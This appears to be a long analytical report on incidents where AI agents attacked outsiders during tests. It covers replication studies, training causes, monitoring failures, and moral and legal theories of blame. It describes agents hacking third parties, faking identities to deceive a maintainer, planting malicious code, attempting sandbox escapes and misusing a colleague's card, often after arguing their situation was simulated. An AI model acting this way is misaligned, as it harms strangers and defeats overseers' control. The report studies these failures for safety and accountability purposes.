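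After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section to the summary with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

This behavior looks harder to stop than that of the model in Anthropic's re-runs, which gave up its route when it read in one line that a computer was real. The position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic's line was in the most recent text the model had read, while AISI's facts were in a summary that was soon followed by the model's own turns.

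Six of the seven models in this part of the study, all but Opus 5.5, often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question, since only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly showed it when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Even so, Li and colleagues found the same gap between recognising a norm and obeying it when they studied performance targets, and here someone could have been hurt.

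Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered plainly invalid. For instance, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was a planted AI persona, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers take this one-sidedness as a sign of motivated reasoning, which is much the same fault that Anthropic calls biased reasoning. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real and bad arguments on the question would therefore mostly support the wrong conclusion even without a motive. The researchers also observed that Mythos 5 produced more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, which is better evidence because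 it means that lack of ability does not explain them.

### Other models in the same position

The gym case did not show how another model would have acted on the same flawed software. Anthropic could test this on nine of its models by giving them the transcripts at the critical moments and letting each take one turn.

When the incident was re-run from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time. Most of the other models held back more than half the time, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 always did. The environment was identical, so the difference must come from the models. But Opus 5 almost never held back in re-runs from the point where the research model had begun to attack its neighbours, so a model that is careful in one situation can be as bad as any other in the next.

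A model's single turn in a transcript written by another model is weak evidence of how it would behave from the beginning, so Anthropic and AISI built new simulated exercises. In Anthropic's main exercise, the model could solve the task only by going outside the permitted scope, on a simulated internet. Another set of tasks, mostly ordinary software work, could be completed only by testing or breaking the limits of a sandbox. AISI wrote 100 hacking scenarios, each starting from a summary of earlier failed attempts, and recorded how far the model went towards attacking an outsider.

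| Model | Severe harm, Anthropic's hacking exercise | Attempted to leave the sandbox | Tried to deliver malicious code, AISI's scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | not tested |
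| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

Severe harm here includes faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 stands out in both hacking tests. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other production models in every replication, but its own figures show that Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often.

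A third replication copied parts of the attack on Hugging Face but made the exploits easy, so that it measured willingness to attack rather than skill. None of these eight models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in ways that encourage reward hacking did so in 38% of runs.

In AISI's tests of other models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 mostly gave practical obstacles as their reason for not attacking, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A more skilful model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might well have gone further.

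Greater capability doesn't have to make conduct worse, however. Mythos 5.1 is the most capable Claude model in the table, and its rates are far below those of Mythos 5. Mythos 5 did not bear out the hope, expressed in July, that more advanced models would behave better, but its successors may, provided that the simulations measured the right thing.

### A simulation of a mistake about simulation

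In every run of Anthropic's hacking exercise that ended in severe harm, the model had written that at least part of its situation was fake. In 76% of the harmful Mythos 5 runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors.

The model was right that it was in a simulation, but in the original incidents the same claim was false. It is therefore hard to tell from a replication whether a model would stop for real people or would call anything a simulation if that let it continue. The rates may overstate how often models would behave badly on the real internet, also because, according to Anthropic, the model running the exercise actively tries to provoke bad behaviour.

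A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may also behave better than it would in real work, which biases the results in the other direction. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Newer Claude models, which had low attack rates, raised the possibility much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement from Mythos 5 to its successors is real. GPT-6 Astra's behavior is even harder to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it wrote that its tool outputs were fabricated.

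Researchers can't remove these doubts by testing models on the real internet, since that would repeat the original harm. They can make the simulations more convincing, as both organisations are trying to do, and compare models under identical conditions. For now, the figures of 82% and about 30% are good evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually willing to cause harm in a rigged exercise, but they don't estimate how often any of these models would attack a stranger.

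AISI recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. This seems right, because some models write the same thing during real tasks. A developer that excused every such case would have excused the PyPI attack.

### What training may have contributed

Blaming "the model" can hide decisions that people made when they trained it. Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning, but it did find one decision that it now regards as a mistake.

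While training Mythos 5, Anthropic had a few early training tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model earned its reward only by accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version with these tasks and another without them, and also penalized the second version for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

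A later experiment suggests that this choice left Mythos 5 with more biased reasoning. The researchers took the model from midway through its training and continued training it on a broader set of alignment tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The broader set included tasks that did not exist when Anthropic made its choice, so the experiment does not show exactly what the tasks available then would have achieved.

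Faulty training tasks may also have taught bad habits. In some simulated websites and computer programs, the intended solution was missing. Mythos 5 sometimes responded by inventing data, guessing large numbers of passwords or resetting other people's accounts, and justified this on the grounds that the setting was simulated. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card because the setting was "a sandbox anyway". Such behaviour occurred in about 0.025% of its training episodes and became rarer during training, so training does not seem to have rewarded it consistently. But a model that spends most of its training in simulations may come to assume that it is always in one.

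These findings make the incidents fit the theory of incomplete objectives more closely. The released version suited the people who tried it because it asked fewer questions and gave up less easily. Nobody measured how the same tendencies would affect outsiders when a task had no permitted solution. According to Anthropic, its tests before release had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no solution within its scope.

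### Why the blame does not divide into percentages

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been closed to the internet as intended. It also believes the models should have stopped. Both can be true because a harm can have several necessary causes. In these incidents, either a closed connection or a careful model would have prevented the harm to strangers.

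Showing that one cause was necessary therefore does not establish its share of the blame. If the replication rates held in the original exercise, replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 5 would have reduced severe harm from 82% of runs to 31%, a drop of about 62%. Closing the connection would have prevented all of it. These percentages measure how much harm each repair would have prevented. They add up to 162% because the two repairs would have prevented much of the same harm, so they cannot be shares of responsibility.

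The answer also depends on the comparison, so two people can explain the same break-in differently and both be right. An engineer who repairs test environments will naturally compare the test with a properly sealed one and attribute the break-in to the open connection, while an alignment researcher will naturally compare Mythos 5 with another model in the same open test and attribute it to Mythos 5's conduct.

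The incidents had more than two necessary causes. According to Anthropic, the filters it applies to Claude Fable 5 would have stopped the three main incidents within the first 7,000 tokens, mostly because the prompt described an attack. A working command for giving up would have ended the research model's run, and a different company name would have spared Opus 4.7's victim. Anthropic or its partner controlled each of these factors, so having many causes does not mean that many parties were responsible.

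Asking which repairs are available is more useful than asking whether the environment or the model was at fault. A tester can close a connection that nobody wanted open. But an agent that books gym classes or answers email has to reach other people's systems to be useful, so its operator can't cut it off from them, and preventing harm depends more on how the model behaves when it gets stuck.

### Systems, people or rogue agents

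Some commentators see these incidents as a systems problem. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, acknowledges that the cases involved different failures but says they all lacked monitoring, and that "You just don't test without monitoring."

This is hard to dispute as advice, and live monitoring would have shortened runs that lasted up to 34 hours, but it is incomplete as a diagnosis. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool had raised an alert in June and staff had let the test continue. A monitor can also make the same mistake as the model it is checking. Anthropic's monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's written reasoning, and about half when the researchers hid that reasoning.

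Others fault the people who trained and tested the models. The organisations themselves have conceded much of this. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI's statement that its own design choices and configurations to some degree "enabled the behaviour". AISI (2026) adds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Anthropic has admitted to a badly checked connection, a prompt without limits and a mistake in training. This criticism is compatible with the finding that the models behaved badly. Because a developer chooses the rewards used to train its model, it is responsible for the model's conduct in a way that it would not be for an employee's.

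A further objection is that an agent doing its assigned task has not "gone rogue". If the phrase means that the agent adopted a purpose of its own, the objection is correct about Anthropic's four incidents, in which the company found no goal beyond the exercise. AISI's incident involved more deception. Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, and Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty". Järviniemi and colleagues still think the most likely motive was to finish the task. People who hear "rogue" may look for a hidden rebellion, when the danger was that the model pursued an ordinary goal too far.

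The older theory of goal-directed systems roughly predicted this behaviour. Mythos 5 tried to acquire an email address, a phone number and money in order to get a flag, much as Omohundro's argument about resources would suggest. But the re-runs count against the stronger claim that any capable system with a goal behaves this way. The research model gave up as soon as it was allowed to, Opus 4.7 obeyed an explicit prohibition, and several models declined to take the step Mythos 5 had taken. The pressure towards such shortcuts seems to be general, but how far a model yields to it depends heavily on training.

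### An outside check

METR does not appear to have published findings on Anthropic's incidents yet. Its agreement with the company, announced in September, was for an initial eight weeks, with a possible extension. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), covers a different document. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto its publication.

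In July, METR set out questions for outside investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, they include whether investigators can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. To answer them, investigators would need to run the models themselves, see complete transcripts and interview staff. Anthropic's description of the agreement mentions transcripts and employees but not training data. Nobody outside the company has yet been able to test its account of why Mythos 5 was worse than its successors.

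## Moral argument, and how people assign blame

The re-runs showed which repairs would have prevented the break-ins, but not who deserves blame, because a person can cause harm without doing anything wrong. A driver who services their car and keeps to the speed limit does not deserve blame for hitting someone when a brake pipe bursts, even though they caused the injury.

### Control and knowledge

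On the usual view, people deserve blame for a harm only if they had control over their actions and knew, or should have known, what might result. With most machines, it is fairly easy to tell who meets both conditions. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the example of a candle. Someone who burns down their house by using a candle in the ordinary way is responsible, since everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. On this account, an operating manual transfers control from the maker to the operator because it sets out what the machine will do.

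Nobody can write such a manual for an AI agent, because people use agents to avoid having to specify the steps. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) calls this underspecification and lists it as one of four characteristics that make a system more of an agent. The others are acting on the world without a human in between, behaving as if built to achieve a particular objective, and making long chains of decisions that depend on one another. Underspecification weakens knowledge, because the person who sets the goal does not know how the agent will pursue it. Control is also weaker when the agent acts without a human in between, because nobody can stop a bad decision before it takes effect.

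### Two arguments that nobody is responsible

Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. Machines that learn while they operate pick up behaviour from their surroundings that neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control.
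3. So for some of what these machines do, nobody has enough control to be responsible.
4. Society cannot realistically do without such machines.
5. So society has to find a way of dealing with harms for which nobody is responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias says such mistakes are unavoidable in a machine that learns by trial and error.

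Bird's agent did not learn its conduct from the gym's booking system, since developers normally finish training a language model before they release it. But the second premise still applies in another form. Matthias notes that people cannot look at the numbers inside a neural network and tell what it has learned, so they have to infer this by testing. The re-runs showed how much a model's conduct can change when one sentence of its input changes.

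The weak step is from the second premise to the third. The elevator's maker could not predict that particular wait, but could have programmed the elevator never to leave anyone waiting for more than five minutes. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge of how often a machine fails because it does not rule out any particular error, but knowing the general risk is often enough for blame. Someone who throws bricks off a roof is still to blame for hitting a passer-by, even without knowing whom they would hit.

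Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot did this, it would be a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom to put on trial:

1. It is ethical to use a weapon in war only if there is someone whom it is just to hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
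2. Unless the programmers were negligent, they are not responsible, because they could neither predict nor control the weapon's choice.
3. The officer who sent the weapon is not responsible, because the weapon chose its own target.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. There is no other candidate, so it is unethical to use such weapons.

Sparrow applies this only to future weapons with much more autonomy than those of 2007, and he compares the 2007 weapons to artillery that sometimes misses. He uses child soldiers to explain how a soldier could be beyond a commander's control without being responsible. Children make real choices in battle but do not fully understand the moral meaning of what they do. The example arguably works against him, since most people would severely blame a commander who sent children to fight. Sparrow could answer that the commander is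 guilty of using children but not of each killing they commit. That answer would be a large concession, because it means that somebody deserves blame.

The first premise is also much more plausible for war than for errands. Sparrow thinks killing people without anyone being answerable treats them like vermin. Few people would say the same about losing a place in a gym class. People accept that some everyday harms are accidents, and Matthias himself observes that societies spread the cost of these through taxes and insurance.

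### Accepting a risk

One reply to both arguments is that nobody has to run an agent. An operator who knows an agent is unpredictable and runs it anyway is in control of that choice, even if not of what the agent does later. This reply rejects Matthias's premise that responsibility requires predicting the machine's behaviour, and Sparrow's premises that clear the programmers and the officer of responsibility. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) take a similar view in *The risks of autonomous machines*. They argue that the harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators, and that the real problem is machines whose level of risk is morally unacceptable.

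Sparrow anticipated the reply. He agrees that an officer who fires artillery, accepting that some shells will land in the wrong place, is responsible when they do. But he thinks it is odd to treat a "smart" weapon the same way, because its makers advertise it as more reliable than a shell, and because its autonomy lies in choosing targets, not merely in missing them. This does not successfully defend his third premise. Even if the weapon really is more reliable, the officer has still taken a risk, though a smaller one that may deserve less blame.

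What people should have known also changes over time. Someone who gave an agent broad permissions in early 2025 had little public evidence of what might happen. By the end of 2026, developers had published accounts of agents breaking into strangers' systems and deceiving people, so an operator who gives an agent the same permissions now has much less of an excuse. Developers had some of this evidence earlier, from their own tests.

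It is unclear exactly what people deserve blame for. Suppose two operators give the same careless permissions to copies of the same agent, and only one copy harms somebody. Both operators took the same risk, and the difference in outcome seems to be luck. If people deserve blame for taking the risk, both operators deserve the same amount, although hardly anyone will blame the one whose agent did no damage. And if the risk was reasonable, nobody deserves blame for the harm.

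### Taking responsibility in advance

A second reply is to assign responsibility to a role before anything goes wrong. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft's operation, as Elish notes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), although the autopilot controls most of a typical flight. A company could likewise name one employee who answers for everything its agents do.

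Sparrow considers this solution and rejects it as unfair, because the officer would be punished for choices outside their control. Defenders of the solution argue that it is not unfair if the person accepted the role freely and knew what it involved. They can therefore accept that the officer did not choose the target and still reject the conclusion of Sparrow's third premise.

Kiener (2022) asks whether people can bridge a responsibility gap at will. The answer probably depends on the kind of responsibility they try to take on. A manager can acquire a duty to explain, apologise and pay by accepting a role, but it is much less clear that anyone can come to deserve blame just by agreeing to. A parent who pays for a window their child broke does not become the person who broke it. Assigning responsibility in advance therefore gives victims someone to turn to, but it does not show that anyone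 was at fault. It is fair only if the role comes with powers such as the authority to restrict an agent's permissions or switch it off.

### Shared fault

A third reply is that several people can be at fault together. In Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Carol, an engineer, designs software that makes a car speed up when its sensors detect a clear road. The software sometimes treats a gap in fog as a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash.

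Kiener thinks both are responsible for the whole crash. He quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". If two assassins each fire a fatal shot, neither can claim to have committed half a murder, because the presence of another wrongdoer is not an excuse. The laboratory incidents fit this view well, since Anthropic's faults in training a model were no less serious because someone had also left a connection open. The parties do, however, have to divide the financial cost of the harm.

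By responsibility, Kiener means answerability, a duty to account for what one did, so he does not claim that Carol and Dan deserve blame. In his view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type, even if they fully met that obligation. He takes an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver kills a child through sheer bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous to shrug and drive off, and the parents are entitled to hear from the driver what happened.

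If responsibility means answerability, Matthias's first premise is false, because a person can be answerable without having had enough control. Kiener does not dispute the premise if responsibility means blame. His account is still useful for harm caused by agents, because strangers who lose something often want an explanation first. On this view, Bird owed an explanation to the member who lost their place, whether or not he had been careless. Kiener expects the practical problem to be that too many people are responsible. A victim could easily spend months being referred from one company to the next.

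### Is there a gap at all?

Some writers deny that the gap exists. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* argues against both the pessimists who want to halt AI because of the gap and the optimists who want to bridge it, since both assume that technology has opened one. He thus rejects Matthias's third premise, that nobody is responsible for some of the things these machines do.

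Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is often grouped with these writers, but his position is milder. He defines a gap as a case in which a system's autonomy leaves nobody responsible for what it did. He then describes an engineer who builds an unpredictable vehicle and sends it out without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. The engineer is plainly to blame, despite the vehicle's autonomy. So believers in the gap must either say that autonomy excuses negligence, which is absurd, or accept that gaps arise only when everyone involved took proper care. They would then still have to describe such a case and explain why it is so bad.

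Königs rejects the common answer that companies would become careless if nobody could blame them, because careless companies remain open to blame and a gap could protect only careful ones. He also rejects Sparrow's premise that war requires someone to be responsible for each death. Under the accepted rules of war, soldiers must spare civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and use the least harmful means available. An army can follow or break those rules whether or not anyone is to blame for a particular death. Königs thinks the best way to show civilians respect is to avoid killing them.

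Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is mostly about the word "gap", since Königs says in a footnote that if a gap is by definition a problem, he is simply claiming that there are no gaps. John Danaher goes further than Königs in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* and argues that some gaps are welcome. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

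Königs has the stronger argument for the incidents known so far, because in nearly all of them someone had clearly been careless. They had left a token with full permissions in a file, run a hacking test without watching it, or told an agent to reply to people without asking first.

In the Melbourne case, Anthropic and the software provider each had foresight and control over the general type of harm. Anthropic could foresee that its models would sometimes work around obstacles, and it controlled their training. The software provider could foresee that somebody might misuse an unprotected cancellation command, and it controlled the software. The remaining question is whether they took reasonable care. Bird may also have been careless in granting such broad permissions. The case looks like a responsibility gap only if we ask who could have foreseen the cancellation itself, because then the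 party with foresight and the party with control seem to be different. It is better described as several small faults. A real gap would need a careful developer, a careful operator and a sound outside system, and none of the well-documented cases has all three.

### Many hands

Even if somebody is to blame, outsiders may be unable to find out who. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers, and Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisited them. The first is "many hands", which means that when many people contribute to an outcome, it is difficult to attribute it to any of them. The others are treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it.

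One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error, so the technician delivered another. So many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that it was hard to see what the key individuals had done wrong.

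The problem of many hands differs from a responsibility gap, in which the facts are known but nobody meets the conditions for blame. With many hands, several people may meet those conditions, but the facts are scattered among companies that have reasons not to disclose them. Logs and investigations therefore help with the problem of many hands but not with a responsibility gap.

Agents increase the number of parties who might be responsible, because one company may train the model, another write the harness and a third supply the tools. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief, says that the companies at the end of this chain often bear an unfair share of the legal burden because they have less bargaining power in contracts. It proposes that responsibility should shift from users towards developers as agents become more autonomous, in line with the principle that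 blame should go to whoever has control. The principle is sound, but control depends on more than autonomy. For example, the person who started MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Shambaugh, had deliberately given it a great deal of autonomy.

### The moral crumple zone

People who cannot see the whole chain of causes behind a harm tend to blame the person closest to the machine. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person has little control but takes the blame, which protects the reputations of the technology and its designers.

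Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them wrongly pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. Its angle then became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. American headlines blamed the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft.

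In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Within days, video showed the driver looking down, and the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's factory-fitted braking system would probably have stopped it in time, but that system was off whenever Uber's software was driving.

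The pilots and the safety driver made mistakes, and Elish does not deny it, but she argues that the blame they received was out of proportion to their control. She chose the cases to illustrate a pattern, so they do not show how common it is. She gives the Therac-25 as an exception. The technicians there could not see the fault, and investigators had traced it to the software before the public heard of the accidents.

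Approval steps could easily turn the users of agents into crumple zones, since people stop reading requests that come too often. If an approved step deletes a database, there will be a record that the user agreed to it. Whether the user deserves the blame depends on whether they could tell from the request what would happen and had a realistic chance to consider it. By that test, the Amazon engineers who let Kiro change a live system were not crumple zones, because they could have required a second person's approval and did not.

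### A plane ticket for a cheesecake

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes an imaginary case that brings these ideas together. A user who does not live in Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The paper names something each party could have done. The last column of the table adds what that party would have needed to know to do it.

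| Party | Possible precaution | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Make the model better at following users' goals | That the model sometimes misreads requests badly |
| Operator | Require the user's approval before the agent acts | That agents make mistakes |
| User | Refuse to let the agent spend money | How unreliable this agent was |
| Airline | Require a human to confirm each purchase | That agents were buying tickets |

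Preventing the purchase did not require anyone to foresee a ticket to Japan specifically. The operator has the weakest excuse, because its precaution required the least specific knowledge and only one click from the user. The developer could have made the mistake rarer but not impossible. Shavit and colleagues assume that the agent was commonly known to be unreliable, which makes the user look careless. If the operator had advertised the agent as a safe way to shop, most of the user's blame would move to the operator. The airline sold a ticket to a customer who paid for it, and checking every purchase would inconvenience people who had no agent.

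The user would have trouble proving any of this. They can see a charge on their card, but not whether the model misread the request, the operator's instructions were bad or a shopping tool returned the wrong item. This difficulty is known as the problem of many hands. Suppose the operator had required approval, but its message read "Purchase 3 of 7: cheesecake supplies" and the user clicked "yes". The user would seem to be at fault, even though the message left out the only fact that mattered.

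Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it. This aim is sensible, but it concerns incentives, not what anyone deserves. It may be efficient to make even a careful operator pay. The paper comes from a company that develops and deploys agents, and it makes no firm recommendation on how to divide accountability.

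### Can the agent itself be to blame?

The case for blaming an agent begins with the two conditions. The gym agent understood the flaw it exploited and could have reported that the class was full. When asked, Claude Opus 4.7 could tell that it had no permission for its attack, and it obeyed an explicit prohibition. A person with the same information and options, who responded to reasons in the same way, would deserve blame.

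Sparrow argues against blaming the machine itself. He holds that blame makes sense only for something that people could punish, and that punishment has to make its target suffer. An owner could confine, damage or destroy a machine, but this would be punishment only if the machine's suffering mattered morally, and mattered so much that people who punished an innocent machine would feel they had wronged it. Such a machine would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be as bad as sending a human. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever qualify.

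This argument depends heavily on punishment. Answerability requires more than an explanation, which a language model can produce on request. A person who explains the harm they did normally also commits to acting differently. PocketOS's agent listed the rules it had broken, but the list did not commit anyone to any change, and the same model would have no record of it in its next conversation. A developer can retrain a model to behave better, but that is a repair the developer would make whether or not the model deserved blame.

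Blaming the system may also let people off, a barrier to accountability that Nissenbaum called the computer as scapegoat. Headlines about "rogue" agents encourage this by directing attention away from whoever wrote the instructions or left the connection open. Chan and colleagues take the worry seriously but do not deny that AI systems are agents, because people who insist that software only follows instructions will overestimate how much control developers have and fail to anticipate what goes wrong. They instead separate agency from responsibility. An employee is an agent, and the employer can still be responsible for hiring someone unsuitable.

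Sparrow holds that nobody else can be responsible for what a truly autonomous agent does. Ordinary cases count against this view. For example, a person who hires a killer is guilty of murder, even though the killer chose freely to kill. If one party's responsibility does not reduce another's, then an agent's developer and operator would deserve just as much blame even if the agent deserved some too. Treating the agent as a scapegoat is therefore a mistake in reasoning, but a company that wants to avoid blame may be tempted to encourage it.

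### What people say about blame

Surveys could show whether the public makes this mistake. Chan and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Sullivan and Fosso Wamba on attitudes to fictional AI robots. Respondents did not usually regard the robots as moral agents and tended to hold the developers morally responsible. Chan and colleagues do not report the sample size or how strong the tendency was, and views about fictional robots may not carry over to an assistant that people use every day. Chan and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Robinette and colleagues in which people in an emergency followed a robot into further danger. They attribute this to the participants' trust that the robot's designers were capable and responsible.

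The survey seems to conflict with Elish's cases, where the press and officials blamed the pilot or the safety driver. Both findings could hold if people blame developers in the abstract but blame the nearest human when they can identify a specific person. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to read versions of the same accident that differ only in whether they mention a human operator and how much that operator could have done. Reactions to the Melbourne case do not settle the question, since commentators with the same few facts blamed different parties.

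Even a large, careful survey of attitudes could not settle who deserves blame, because people's answers depend on what they have heard. In Arizona, the police chief spoke in Uber's favour before investigators reported on the software and the braking system. People might have answered differently before and after that report, although it did not change how much control the driver had had. A majority can also be wrong when it has all the facts, for instance if it blames an operator more because the harm turned out worse than the operator could have foreseen.

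Attitudes still affect what happens to people. When a harm makes people angry and nobody clearly deserves blame, they may look for someone to punish anyway, and the nearest human is the easiest to find. Elish suggests that such perceptions of blame can enter accident reports and formal rules. She also warns that people who believe an accident was their own fault may never use their legal rights.

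## Law: statutes, court cases and bills

Someone who loses money because of an agent can often win compensation without establishing who deserves blame. Most such claims fall under tort law, which determines when one party must pay for harming another. In the United States, this is mostly state law, much of it developed by judges case by case. A victim might rely on negligence, product liability, vicarious liability or strict liability, and the same accident can lead to a different outcome under each.

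### One accident under four theories

Suppose a café asks an agent to cut the electricity bill it shares with the florist next door. The agent needs to control only the café's equipment, but the café gives it a login for the whole building. The agent switches off the florist's cold room, and $40,000 worth of flowers spoil. The florist has never dealt with the agent or its developer.

| Theory | What the florist must show | Who would probably pay |
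|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the loss | The café |
| Product liability | A defect in the agent, or a missing warning, caused the loss | The developer |
| Vicarious liability | The agent did something wrongful while working for someone, as an employee might | The café, if a court accepts the comparison |
| Strict liability | The agent caused the loss | Whichever party the law names |

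In a negligence case, an American court may use the Learned Hand test, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a restricted login would have cost the café $200 to set up, and the broad one carried a 1% chance of this accident. The restriction would have saved an expected $400, so the café was careless not to use it. If the restricted login would have cost $1,000, the café acted reasonably in using the broad one, and the florist would get nothing from the café.

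The developer may also have been careless, but this is harder to prove. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, notes that a harmful action can result from poor development or from the ordinary errors of a good system, and that victims lack the information to tell which. One remedy comes from medical malpractice law, where a doctor whose carelessness reduced a patient's chance of recovery pays in proportion to the reduction. If proper testing would have had a 30% chance of preventing the accident, the developer would owe the florist 30% of the loss, or $12,000.

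In a product liability claim, the florist would normally have to prove something close to negligence. Liability is strict for a manufacturing defect, such as a faulty sensor, so the manufacturer pays however careful it was. But Herbosch explains that most harmful AI outputs come from training, which courts usually treat as part of the design. For a design defect, the florist would normally have to show that the developer could reasonably have made the agent safer, for example by having it ask before it switched off a neighbour's equipment. The developer would also argue that the café chose the login.

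A system that its developer has not sold may fall outside product liability. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* lists internal deployment among the limits on product liability's scope. This matters because the break-ins that made agents a political issue in 2026 happened during the developers' own tests.

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer supervised them well. If a café employee had carelessly switched off the cold room, the café would owe the florist $40,000. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort, so a court would have to extend the rule by analogy. It would also have to decide what counts as carelessness in an agent, and whether the agent works for the café or for the developer.

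Strict liability would suit the florist best. American courts traditionally apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to keeping wild animals. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, the software executive Jack Nelson compares AI companies to a tiger's owner who left the cage unlocked. The comparison supports a tougher rule than Nelson suggests, because the owner is traditionally liable even if the cage was locked. However, the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful.

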